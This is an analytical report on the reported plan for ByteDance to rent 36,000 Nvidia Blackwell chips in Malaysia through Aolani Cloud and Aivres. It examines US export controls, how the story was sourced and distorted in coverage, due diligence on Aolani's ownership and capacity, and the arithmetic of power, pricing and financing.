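# Aolani Cloud, Aivres and the supply chain behind ByteDance's Blackwell cluster in Malaysia

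## What was reported in March 2026 and what was confirmed

On 12 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of AI chips, which US rules bar from export to China. Aolani Cloud, a young Singapore company, would own the servers and rent their computing power to ByteDance. Aivres, which assembles servers around Nvidia's chips, would supply them. The Journal's sources said the hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion.

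Named sources have confirmed little of the reported deal. Aolani and Nvidia both replied to reporters, but neither company's published reply mentions the 36,000 chips. ByteDance did not respond to Reuters' questions.

### Chips, racks and licences

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very many simple calculations at the same time, which is most of the work in training an AI model and in running it afterwards. Large models need thousands of chips working together, so suppliers sell them by the rack, a cabinet full of servers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack-sized system that links 72 Blackwell chips so that they work as one machine. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* identified the machines in the Malaysian plan as 500 of these racks, which gives exactly 36,000 chips. ("GPU", for graphics processing unit, is the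 trade's usual word for an AI chip.)

Aivres and Aolani are intermediaries between Nvidia and the people who train models. Aivres is a server maker (OEM), a company that buys Nvidia's chips or boards, builds them into servers or racks and sells those. Aolani is a neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips.

Exporters of US technology need a licence, which is the government's permission to send a controlled product abroad, for some destinations and recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which ones. It also keeps the Entity List of organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's AI chips typically needed no licence for Malaysia in March 2026, though the exporter still had to run compliance checks, and ByteDance was not on the Entity List. According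 to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026), the weakness in the rules was that they limited where chips could go, but not necessarily who could use them remotely.

That changed in November 2026, when the US restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in foreign data centres, as Stan reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Within weeks, ByteDance was moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese alternatives, according to unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

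### Who owns the hardware at each link

The reported chain has four links, and the hardware changes owner twice on the way down.

1. Nvidia designs the chips and sells them to server makers. It no longer owns them after that, but it keeps a say in where they end up, because it vets the cloud companies that its products may reach, even when a server maker makes the sale.
2. Aivres builds the chips into finished systems. It owns the hardware only until Aolani buys it. (Who owns Aivres is a separate question, and an awkward one.)
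3. Aolani buys the systems, installs them in Malaysia and runs them. It is the owner from then on.
4. ByteDance owns nothing. It sends its work to the machines over a network and gets the results back, an arrangement that export lawyers call remote access.

The most important link in the March 2026 reports was the one between Aolani and ByteDance. If Aolani owned the chips and kept them in Malaysia, the export was a shipment to a Singapore company's site in Malaysia, and ByteDance was a customer for a service. If ByteDance had some claim on the chips, such as an option to buy them at the end of the term, that description would be harder to defend. Aolani told the Journal that its customers do not own the chips and have no claims over them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The contract would settle whether ByteDance has such a claim,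 but none of the press accounts quotes one.

Legal ownership of the cluster also doesn't establish who is funding it. Tom's Hardware described the cluster as "formally" Aolani's and said it was unclear who was paying for it.

Under ByteDance's plan, the chips stay in Malaysia and only data crosses the border, so the plan does not involve smuggling. The Decoder contrasts it with a report from late 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training on thousands of Blackwell chips moved into China from data centres in Southeast Asia.

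### On whose word each claim rests

Most readers learned of the Journal's article second-hand, chiefly from Reuters, which published a first version of its report on 12 March and an updated version by its reporters Tanna and Christy the same day. The main claims are listed below, grouped by who vouches for them.

| Claim | On whose word | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 Blackwell systems with some 36,000 B200 chips, in Malaysia, for ByteDance's use | Unnamed people, to the Journal | Reuters |
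| Hardware cost likely above $2.5 billion | Unnamed people, to the Journal | The Decoder |
| Aivres as supplier, Aolani as owner and operator | Unnamed people, to the Journal | Tom's Hardware |
| First payments already made | "Reportedly", with no source given | Tom's Hardware |
| ByteDance has rented servers with Nvidia's older H100 chips from Aolani in Malaysia since February 2025 | The Journal; the retellings do not name its source | The Decoder |
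| Aolani's holding company is in the Cayman Islands | Company registry documents, which the Journal cited | Tom's Hardware |
| Aolani runs about $100 million worth of hardware at present | Aolani's spokesman, on the record | Reuters |
| Aolani obeys all export rules and wants many customers, in Asia and beyond | Aolani's spokesperson, on the record | Tanna and Christy |
| Nvidia reviews every cloud partner before supplying it | Nvidia's spokesperson, on the record | Tanna and Christy |

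The top three rows contain everything that makes the deal remarkable. The on-record statements are all true of Aolani whether or not the plan exists. Nvidia's best-known statement, that the export rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries", is a general reading of the law and does not confirm an order, a site or a customer.

Still, the replies make the report more likely to be right about a plan, though they are weak evidence on whether it went ahead at the reported size. Both companies had the chance to deny the story, and neither did in the published replies. Aolani volunteered that its customers have no claims over the chips, which is an odd thing to say if ByteDance is not one of them. It also volunteered the $100 million figure, which makes the company look less ready because it means the plan would multiply its hardware about 25 times.

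Reuters said in its first version that it could not immediately verify the Journal's report. The update by Tanna and Christy omits that sentence, Aivres's name and the condition "if the plan goes through". It adds only the general statements from Nvidia and Aolani, and its sentences about the 36,000 chips still rely on the Journal's unnamed sources. A reader who saw only the update could easily mistake the missing caveat for confirmation.

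### How a plan became a purchase

The Journal described a plan still in preparation. Newsquawk's *ByteDance reportedly plans to tap NVIDIA (NVDA) Blackwell processors*, a headline for traders, says the companies are working "on plans to use some 500" systems. Within hours, retellings presented the plan as complete. One website republished the first Reuters text as Tanna and Christy's *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) and added a summary line saying ByteDance "has been able to acquire 36,000 B300 chips". The summary line has the wrong chip, since the B300 is a later Blackwell model, and turns a possible rental into a completed purchase, although the text below still includes the words "if the plan goes through". Five days after the Journal's report, w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) said in its headline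 that the chips were already in place, and its text confused the 500 systems with 500 chips.

Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* made errors that matter more to a lender or a lawyer. It said ByteDance would buy the chips and planned to "inject" $2.5 billion. The Journal's figure was an estimate of the hardware's cost, and the reported buyer is Aolani. Engadget also wrote that Aolani had told Reuters that ByteDance would be just one of many customers. In the text by Tanna and Christy, Aolani speaks only of serving multiple companies and does not name ByteDance. Engadget thus turned a general remark about the business into an on-record admission that ByteDance would be a customer, which is the relationship a checker would most like to confirm.

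The specialist site Tom's Hardware published one of the more careful accounts in most respects, but its headline said Nvidia "confirms no objections" and a line below it put BIS "on board". The article quotes nobody from BIS. If shipments to Malaysia typically needed no licence, BIS may never have had to take a view, so its silence cannot count as approval.

A search on this deal returns a dozen or more articles, but they don't corroborate each other because they are all copies of one article, with varying degrees of distortion. It helps to find the earliest version of each claim, check which verb it uses, and ask who could have known.

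### What Aolani has disclosed since

Since March, Aolani has said more about its hardware but not about ByteDance. *Aolani & Rafay deploy NVIDIA DSX OS on GB200 NVL72* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 Aolani announced it was installing Nvidia's management software on GB200 NVL72 systems, the type of rack Tom's Hardware had named. Aolani therefore had, or was receiving, racks of that type. The announcement does not give the number of chips, their location or the customer.

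Aolani (2026) came closer to giving a count in a September press release, which announced 22,000 additional chips for Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027. These would bring the company's total to "over 48,000", leaving roughly 26,000 for everything else it runs or has on order, well short of the 36,000 in the March plan. Perhaps the plan shrank, part of it was late, or Aolani counts differently. The release does not mention the plan, and the new chips are Blackwell Ultra models rather than B200s. In October, Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reported that Aolani had committed to about 80 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia in 2026.

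### Why ByteDance wants computing power abroad

The clearest reason for putting the cluster in Malaysia is that ByteDance cannot legally have Blackwell chips in China. The US government had loosened its export controls on some Nvidia products by March 2026, but not on Blackwell chips, and in November 2025 it had even blocked Nvidia from shipping China the B30A, a deliberately weakened Blackwell chip, according to The Decoder.

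ByteDance might instead have bought the H200, from the generation before Blackwell, but those purchases had stalled as well. In early February 2026 the US was willing to license a sale to ByteDance, but Nvidia had not accepted the conditions, which included a requirement to know its customers well enough to keep the chips from China's military, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). The US later cleared about ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* reports that none had shipped and that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed Beijing for blocking the purchases. China had reportedly approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s in January, so its policy either changed or was never as open as it looked.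 Chinese regulators had already asked companies in August 2025 to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips and then pressed them to use Chinese ones, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. A cluster in Malaysia avoids both governments' restrictions because its chips don't need an American licence for China and don't pass through Chinese customs.

ByteDance also earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has sizable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, according to The Decoder. Its AI products for foreign users include the chatbot Dola and the video maker Dreamina. In January 2026 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz counted five ByteDance apps among the world's 50 most popular consumer AI apps. The same month ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that the goal was "to reach the very top in AI", according to DigitalToday.

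The Journal reported that the Malaysian chips were for research and development outside China and for serving customers around the world. That is plausible for a company like ByteDance, but "outside China" describes where the machines are, and a finished model is a file that a company can copy anywhere. w.media describes Chinese firms training models in Southeast Asia that can then run on Chinese-made chips in China. The on-record replies don't rule out ByteDance doing the same.

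The Malaysian cluster was part of ByteDance's longer search for computing capacity outside mainland China. While Blackwell was still an upcoming product, ByteDance was planning to spend up to $7 billion in a single year on Nvidia chips outside mainland China, and its co-founder Zhang Yiming was negotiating with data centres across Southeast Asia, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans to invest billions in Nvidia AI chips*. The Journal also reported talks over a second site, a data centre in Indonesia with more than 7,000 B200 chips. In their accounts of these talks, neither DigitalToday nor The Decoder names the operator or reports a signed deal, so the evidence for the Indonesian chips is weaker than for the Malaysian ones.

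The best-documented case is in Norway. In *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (2026), Morales used corporate filings to show that a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, gained the use of more than 2,000 B200 chips from the British neocloud Nscale and supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue for 2025. Nscale's papers for a US stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document listed only Spring as a significant customer. A search of Aolani's records should therefore include the names of ByteDance's subsidiaries.

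## Checking the buyer: who owns and runs Aolani Cloud

Aolani Cloud is a private company that a group of investors set up in late 2023. Its chief executive and one of its investors are publicly known, but its full list of owners, its accounts and its customer contracts are not, which is normal for a private company of its age. Most of the available information therefore comes from Aolani's own press releases. A lender or supplier can check the company much more easily than a reporter can, because they can demand documents before signing.

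### Finding the right company in the registries

A check on an unfamiliar company usually starts with the official register of the country where it is based. Singapore's register is run by the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), and some of its data is free and republished on other websites. For example, ACRA Watch's *YANOLJA CLOUD SOLUTION SINGAPORE PTE. LTD*, a page about an unrelated firm, lists a registration number and date, an address, a code for the line of business and the number of officers, but no shareholders. ACRA sells a fuller profile that names the directors and shareholders.

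For Aolani, that profile would probably lead to the Cayman Islands, where the group has its holding company. The Cayman registry does not make companies' shareholders public, so an outsider's search is likely to stop there. A lender or supplier should ask Aolani for the holding company's shareholder register and a chart of the whole group, up to the people who own it.

Even the first record may be hard to find, because the company goes by both Aolani and Aolani Cloud, and its press releases of September and October 2026 give neither a full legal name nor a registration number. Companies often trade under a name unlike their registered one, so an empty search result for "Aolani" proves little. It is safer to search by registration number, which should appear on a contract or an invoice. The group may also contain several companies. One might own the servers while another signs the contract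 with ByteDance, and either could be a Malaysian subsidiary listed in Malaysia's registry.

Aolani says it was founded and is headquartered in Singapore. Its holding company is in the Cayman Islands and its hardware is in Malaysia. A Tom's Hardware headline called it a "Malaysia cloud operator", which is fair as a description of where the machines are. A compliance form needs to list all three locations because export rules can depend on any of them. A checker can test the headquarters claim by asking where the directors meet, where the senior managers work and who controls the Cayman company.

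### K3 Ventures and its ties to ByteDance

The Decoder names only one of Aolani's investors, the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures. K3 has ties to ByteDance that neither The Decoder nor Tom's Hardware mentioned in March.

K3's founder, Kuok Meng Xiong, is a member of the family behind the Shangri-La hotels and the commodity trader Wilmar. He has sat on the board of the Indian motorcycle maker TVS Motor. According to TVS Motor's short biography, *Kuok Meng Xiong*, K3 has invested in 70 companies, including ByteDance, and Kuok is a director of ByteDance (Singapore). DealStreetAsia's biography, also titled *Kuok Meng Xiong*, lists a board seat at "ByteDance SEA", presumably the Southeast Asian business. Neither biography is dated, so Kuok may since have left the board and K3 may have sold its shares.

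If the ties still held when ByteDance and Aolani made their deal, an investor in Aolani also owned part of ByteDance, and that investor's founder sat on the board of ByteDance's local subsidiary. A lender would want to know whether the contract was negotiated at arm's length, since a contract that wasn't can have an unrealistic price or be easy to exit. A compliance officer would want to know whether ByteDance has any influence over Aolani.

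The ties don't show that it does. K3's shares in ByteDance give ByteDance no stake in K3 or Aolani. The ties also have an obvious innocent explanation. An investor who knew ByteDance well would have known that it needed computing power outside China, and might have backed a company to provide it. A ByteDance shareholding in Aolani would worry me more, but no source reports one. It would be useful to ask Aolani how much of the company K3 owns, who sits on the board, and whether ByteDance or anyone acting for it holds shares, options or convertible loans.

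### The chief executive

Nicholas Chia runs Aolani. According to his Singapore Technology Week speaker biography, *Nicholas Chia*, he has more than 20 years' experience in capital markets and digital infrastructure. He started at Citi, held senior positions at Standard Chartered, OCBC and CLSA, and then worked on data-centre investments and developments at firms including Verdnex Data Centers and Racks Central.

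Chia's background is plausible for the job. A neocloud that wants to grow quickly needs to borrow a lot of money and find buildings with enough electricity, and he has worked on both. He does not appear to have run large AI clusters before, so a lender should also ask who leads the engineering.

Speakers usually supply their own biographies. This one has no dates, so it doesn't show when Chia joined Aolani, and it doesn't list him as a founder. A checker can confirm his main jobs with his former employers and look up his past directorships at ACRA.

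Racks Central is building a 510-megawatt campus for AI chips in the Malaysian state of Johor, as Yong reported in *Johor set to host Southeast Asia's first AI factory campus* (2026). Aolani plans a similar amount of capacity in Malaysia, but Xinhua's report on those plans does not name the landlords. No source connects the two projects, and Aolani's is spread over several sites. Still, if Racks Central is one of the landlords, a lender would want to know on what terms Chia left.

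### The record before the big project

When the Journal published its story in March 2026, Aolani was about two years old and had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance for about 13 months. The reported cost of the ByteDance cluster works out at about $70,000 per chip, and at that price Aolani's $100 million worth of hardware would amount to around 1,400 chips. H100 servers cost less per chip, so the real number may have been two or three thousand. Either number is a small fraction of the 36,000 chips in the plan.

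Tom's Hardware inferred from the H100 lease that Aolani's main business was very likely renting hardware to ByteDance, and that the older cluster was probably a trial run. Both guesses are reasonable, but nobody has disclosed how much of the $100 million worth of hardware ByteDance rented. A list of Aolani's customers, with the revenue from each, would show whether renting to ByteDance was its main business.

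A search of the registries would partly test Aolani's statement that its customers have no claims over the chips. In Singapore and Malaysia, a company that pledges its assets as security generally has to register the pledge, called a charge. If ByteDance had paid in advance and taken security over the servers, a charge in its favour might appear in the register. An option to buy the servers at the end of the lease would not appear, so searching the register doesn't replace reading the contract. Aolani's statement covers only customers, and its lenders may well have a claim on the chips.

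Aolani has announced other business since the summer. In August Aolani (2026) launched a "Token Factory", where customers pay for the text a model processes and produces instead of renting chips. It opened with the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen. These are open models that anyone may run, so offering them does not suggest that the customers are Chinese. In September Aolani (2026) named a customer from outside China when it announced that it would supply computing power to FriendliAI, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for other businesses. Neither announcement gives revenue or the number of chips, so one large customer could still provide most of Aolani's revenue even as the company adds smaller ones.

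### Counting the chips announced since March

In September 2026, Aolani announced 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, which are part of a deal with Nvidia. It expects to install them in early 2027 at two sites, one in Malaysia and one in the Philippines. The release quotes Chia but nobody from Nvidia.

A week later YCO Cloud (2026), a Philippine data-centre company, announced a project with Aolani and Nvidia that would start with more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in the first quarter of 2027. The chip, country and date all match the September deal, so this is almost certainly the Philippine half of it, with the 10,000 chips already included in the 22,000. The YCO release is not fully independent confirmation, because its press contact is the agency that represents Aolani. It does quote two Philippine government undersecretaries, so officials there at least know of the project.

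Without the 22,000, Aolani's announced total of 48,000 falls to about 26,000, which is 10,000 fewer than the ByteDance plan alone. If all 26,000 were in racks of 72, they would fill about 360 racks, compared with the 500 in the March reports. Some of the 26,000 are presumably older H100s, which would make the gap a little wider.

The 26,000 is also far more than Aolani could have had in March. If both of its figures are right, it had bought or ordered more than 20,000 additional chips by September, or was counting on them. So the company did grow on something like the scale that the Journal described, even though the numbers don't match. I can think of several explanations:

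- Aolani ordered fewer chips for ByteDance than the plan called for.
- Part of the order was late or unsigned in September, and Aolani left it out of the total.
- Aolani switched part of the order to the newer Blackwell Ultra. If everything except the YCO project is in Malaysia, Aolani will have about 38,000 chips there in early 2027, which is close to the 36,000 in the plan. This may well be a coincidence. Aolani hasn't said where the 26,000 are, and they include chips for other customers.
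- Aolani doesn't count every chip that it operates. It might leave out machines that belong to a separate financing company, for example.
- The ByteDance cluster fell through, and the 26,000 chips are for other customers.
- The Journal's sources had the number wrong.

The public evidence doesn't strongly favour any of these. A list of the 26,000 chips by model, site, delivery date and customer would show which is right, and Aolani could easily produce one.

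The October announcement covers much more capacity but is much less firm. Aolani signed letters of intent to take 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, according to Xinhua, but such letters usually don't bind either side to the main deal. With the 80 megawatts it had committed to in 2026, this would give Aolani up to 580 megawatts there by 2027. The new sites are due to start operating in the second half of 2027, so Aolani would have to open all of them within about six months to reach 580 megawatts by the end of that year.

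Aolani made these plans before the US changed its rules in November 2026. Tang reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that sales of advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia but not the Philippines, now face additional licence requirements.

### Whether the ByteDance cluster exists

A news search in early December 2026 found no report that anyone had delivered, reduced or cancelled the ByteDance cluster. This is weak evidence for any conclusion, because private companies rarely have to announce such things. Nscale's papers for a US listing helped reveal its ByteDance deal, but Aolani has announced no such listing.

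The best physical evidence is still the July announcement about Aolani's GB200 NVL72 racks from Rafay (2026), which sells software that helps an operator divide a cluster among many customers and manage them separately. ByteDance would have little need for that if it rented the whole cluster, so the racks may have been for someone else. But an operator might also try new software on whatever racks arrived first.

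In October Aolani (2026) announced a trial of power-management equipment on Blackwell hardware, again without giving a number, a site or a customer. So Aolani very probably has some Blackwell racks, but it remains unknown how many it has or whether ByteDance uses any of them.

### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

A compliance officer checking Aolani against a standard list of warning signs would find several. It is a young, fast-growing company with an offshore parent and possibly a dominant customer.

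A checker can't learn much about whether Aolani is honest from its youth or its early approval by Nvidia. Many honest neoclouds are just as young, because demand for AI chips took off only in 2023, but so is Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud that the US suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its founding in 2023 and later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Aolani was set up late in 2023 and says it has been an Nvidia partner since that year, which would mean Nvidia approved it within a few months. The March coverage doesn't accuse Aolani of diverting anything.

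The Cayman holding company is probably the least alarming item on the list. Venture-capital investors in Asia often use one because it lets shareholders from several countries invest under familiar law without an extra layer of tax. It also hides the owners from the public, whatever the reason for choosing it. Refusing to show a lender or supplier the shareholder register would be a much worse sign.

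Cloud companies often grow rapidly on paper, since they sign contracts first and use them to raise money for construction. The Australian company Firmus has seven sites in four countries, but only two are operating, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI just anchored an Australian company's Malaysian data centres*. Aolani's 580 megawatts are also planned capacity. Chip purchases that grow without matching growth in buildings and electricity are a warning sign, because chips with nowhere to run may be going elsewhere. Landlords can help spot this, and they have become more careful. The data-centre owner DayOne is ending its contracts for 18 megawatts with a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia after the US blacklisted Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026).

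It is not known whether ByteDance dominates Aolani's revenue, but with 36,000 chips it almost certainly would. Young cloud companies often begin with one big customer, whose contract helps them borrow and attract others. Morales reports that Nscale's deal with ByteDance helped it win contracts worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft. But Aolani could lose such a customer for reasons outside its control. In November 2026, sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly told neoclouds that they would not supply any company that rented any capacity to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). If they apply this to Aolani, it may have to give up ByteDance to get the 22,000 chips it expects in early 2027.

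## Checking the numbers: chips, power, price and who pays

The figures the Journal reported for the Malaysian cluster are consistent with one another. Aolani also committed to enough data-centre capacity in 2026 to run the cluster, and the rent could plausibly cover the cost. But nobody has said publicly who would lend or advance a company with $100 million worth of hardware the $2.5 billion it would need at the start.

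### Chips and price

Three sums connect the reported figures:

- 500 racks × 72 chips = 36,000 chips
- $2.5 billion ÷ 500 racks = $5 million per rack
- $2.5 billion ÷ 36,000 chips = about $69,400 per chip

The first sum is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone who knew that the order was for about 500 racks could have multiplied by 72 to get the number of chips, so the two figures may not be independent. The match does show that "systems" in the early reports meant racks, because an ordinary AI server usually holds eight chips, and 500 of those would hold only 4,000.

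The price is harder to test, because Nvidia doesn't publish a list price for the GB200 NVL72 and large buyers negotiate. The best-documented comparison is a $105 million loan for the 2,304 B200 chips that ByteDance uses at Nscale's site in Norway, described in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026). That is about $45,600 per chip, but the loan paid for only part of the project, so the full cost was higher. If Nscale paid the same $69,400 per chip, the loan covered 66% of the cost, which is a believable share for a lender. The share would also be believable at $60,000 per chip (76%) or $80,000 (57%), so the comparison shows only that the reported price is in a sensible range.

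It is also unclear what the $2.5 billion hardware estimate includes. The price of a rack covers the chips and the links between them, but a working cluster also needs a network to join the racks, storage, and spare parts. Only some suppliers include all of this in their quotes. If the estimate leaves these extras out, every 10% they add to it would be another $250 million. The building, transformers and chillers are almost certainly separate, and if Aolani rents its space, the landlord pays for most of them and recovers the cost through the rent. A lender should ask Aivres for an itemised quote.

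### How much electricity the cluster needs

Dividing the power capacity of similar sites by their number of chips gives a simple estimate of power per chip, which normally includes networking and storage. Barchart reports 72 megawatts for up to 40,000 chips at the Australian neocloud Sharon AI, and Nvidia reports 360 megawatts for up to 170,000 at a Firmus campus in Indonesia. In September, Aolani reported its own total as more than 100 megawatts for over 48,000 chips.

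| Project | Kilowatts per chip | Kilowatts per 72-chip rack | Megawatts for 36,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharon AI | 1.80 | 130 | 65 |
| Aolani, all sites | 2.08 | 150 | 75 |
| Firmus | 2.12 | 152 | 76 |

The ByteDance cluster would therefore need roughly 65 to 76 megawatts. These ratios are approximate because companies don't always say whether their megawatts include cooling, and because the Sharon AI project uses Blackwell Ultra chips, which draw somewhat more power than B200s.

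According to Xinhua, Aolani had committed to 80 megawatts in Malaysia in 2026. That would be enough for the cluster, but the cluster would use 81% to 95% of it, leaving little for Aolani's other Malaysian chips. If about 12,000 of the 22,000 chips announced in September go to Malaysia, they and the cluster would together need 86 to 102 megawatts, not counting the older H100s.

Aolani's later announcements are more consistent with each other if they don't include the full March cluster. The roughly 38,000 chips it may have in Malaysia in early 2027 would need 79 megawatts at Aolani's own ratio of power to chips, almost exactly the 80 it reported. So the 80 megawatts probably covers all of Aolani's chips in Malaysia, old and new, and the share available to ByteDance is well below 36,000 chips. Aolani could still have more space that it hasn't announced, perhaps under a contract in ByteDance's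 name.

Committed capacity may also include power that the landlord has promised but not yet connected. The lease should give the date when each block of power becomes available, and the electricity bills will later show how much of it Aolani uses.

### What the rent has to cover

An owner of AI chips earns rent by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. To recover the cost of the hardware, the owner has to charge at least

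$2.5 billion ÷ (36,000 chips × 8,760 hours a year × years of life × share of hours rented).

Over four years of full use, this comes to $1.98 per chip-hour. The figure depends heavily on how long the chips generate revenue and how often they sit idle.

| Working life | Rented 100% of the time | Rented 75% | Rented 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.64 | $3.52 | $5.29 |
| 4 years | $1.98 | $2.64 | $3.96 |
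| 5 years | $1.59 | $2.11 | $3.17 |
| 6 years | $1.32 | $1.76 | $2.64 |

The $1.98 excludes interest and electricity. If Aolani borrowed the full $2.5 billion at 10% a year and repaid it in equal monthly instalments over four years, the figure would rise to about $2.41. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about 20 cents. Both rates are illustrative, and Aolani would also have to pay for staff, premises and repairs. A rent of about $3 might be enough if the cluster were fully rented. At that price, ByteDance would pay about $950 million a year.

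Market prices look well above that. Nvidia cites cloud rates of about $5.30 to $7.05 per hour for a B200. At $5.30, an owner would just recover the hardware cost even if the chips lasted only three years and sat idle half the time.

But Nvidia quoted those rates in a blog post arguing that its chips are a good investment, and a tenant that takes 36,000 chips for several years will pay much less than one that rents a few by the hour. By Nvidia's own figures, a one-year rental of the older H100 cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025, compared with roughly $2.00 on demand. A longer and much larger contract should bring a bigger discount.

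Nscale's accounts give a rough idea of what ByteDance has paid. Nscale's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, brought in about $24 million in 2025, according to *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). If all of that was rent for the 2,304 chips, and they went into service when Nscale signed the loan on 12 June, the price was about $2.15 per chip-hour. If they went into service in October, it was about $4.70. The start date isn't public, so we can't tell from these figures whether ByteDance pays enough to cover a cluster like Aolani's. A lender should therefore use the price in the contract, not the market rate.

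The chips' working life is also debatable. Nvidia says its A100, introduced in 2020, is still in commercial use six years later and could last close to a decade, which makes three years look pessimistic for the hardware itself. However, newer chips can push down an older chip's rent long before it stops working. H100 rents rose for a while, with one-year rentals reaching about $2.35 by March 2026, but a lender can't count on a shortage lasting for the whole loan.

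### How a small company pays for a large cluster

Neoclouds routinely buy far more hardware than their own funds would cover. The American neocloud CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion in debt secured on its assets by the end of 2024, according to Fortune (2025). A neocloud usually starts by signing a long contract with a tenant that can clearly pay. With that contract in hand, lenders care less about the neocloud's own size.

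ByteDance could have paid for the whole Malaysian cluster in advance. It raised a $29.6 billion loan, for which banks had offered more than $30 billion, according to Dina's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (2026).

The four common ways to fund or support such a purchase differ in who bears the loss if the tenant leaves early.

| Method | How it would work here | Who loses if ByteDance leaves |
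|---|---|---|
| Prepayment | ByteDance pays some rent before the chips arrive, and Aolani uses the money to pay Aivres | ByteDance, unless it can claim a refund. Aolani would then owe money it had already spent |
| Long lease | ByteDance promises to pay for the full term whether or not it uses the chips | ByteDance, unless the contract lets it out. Then Aolani has chips and no tenant |
| Secured loan | A lender advances much of the price and can seize the chips if Aolani stops paying | Aolani's shareholders first, then the lender if the chips sell for less than the debt |
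| Supplier credit | Aivres lets Aolani pay later, or Nvidia guarantees some of Aolani's debts | The supplier, for whatever it has agreed to cover and Aolani can't pay |

Most deals combine several of these. A long lease brings in no cash upfront, but it can persuade a lender to make a secured loan. In February, Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion loan, secured on AI chips, to buy hardware for several customer contracts. Even a large loan usually doesn't cover the full cost. If a lender financed 66% of Aolani's cluster, as in the Norwegian estimate above, Aolani would still need about $860 million from its shareholders, its tenant or its suppliers.

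If the clause on changes in the law lets ByteDance stop paying when a new export rule makes the service illegal, most of the risk moves back to Aolani and its lenders. In the loan example above, Aolani would still owe almost $2 billion after one year. A new rule can end a contract quickly. Faisal reports that the Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million chip rental in Indonesia after the US issued its November 2026 rule on remote access.

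Little is known about how Aolani planned to fund its purchase. The first payments that Tom's Hardware mentioned could have gone from ByteDance to Aolani, from Aolani to Aivres, or both. A prepayment from ByteDance would explain how such a small company could place the order. It would not by itself make ByteDance the owner of the chips, but it would give ByteDance a large claim on Aolani if the deal collapsed.

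Bank records would be better evidence than the company's accounts. A checker should ask which account paid Aivres and where the money in it came from. Aolani could also name its funders, as some of its competitors do. Zankore, a new AI cloud company in Southeast Asia, has disclosed that the Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo owns 49% of it and is initially committing $800 million over five years, according to Fortune (2026).

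### Nscale's loan for a ByteDance cluster

Nscale is the closest documented comparison, because it too was a young company using a ByteDance deal to raise money. In April 2025, when it was less than a year old, it was trying to raise about $2.7 billion on the strength of a pending partnership with ByteDance, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025). GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play* adds that Nscale expected a $2 billion contract and offered lenders security over its chips, data-centre leases and customer contracts. ByteDance confirmed the talks but indicated that the size might be overstated.

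The loan Nscale signed that June was for $105 million. At $69,400 per chip, the 2,304 chips would have cost about $160 million, a small fraction of what Nscale had described to investors. Its business with Chinese companies later grew. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (December 2026) reported deals with Tencent, ByteDance and others, at various stages. The Aolani plan may follow the same pattern, with a first signed deal much smaller than the plan that reporters or lenders see.

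The loan agreement is also why outsiders know about the arrangement. Nscale filed it with a draft of its listing papers. The agreement named Spring, the source of 73% of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025, because the loan depended on Spring's contract. The Financial Times then connected Spring to ByteDance. If Aolani has borrowed against its ByteDance contract, its loan papers should also name the tenant, but a private company doesn't have to publish them.

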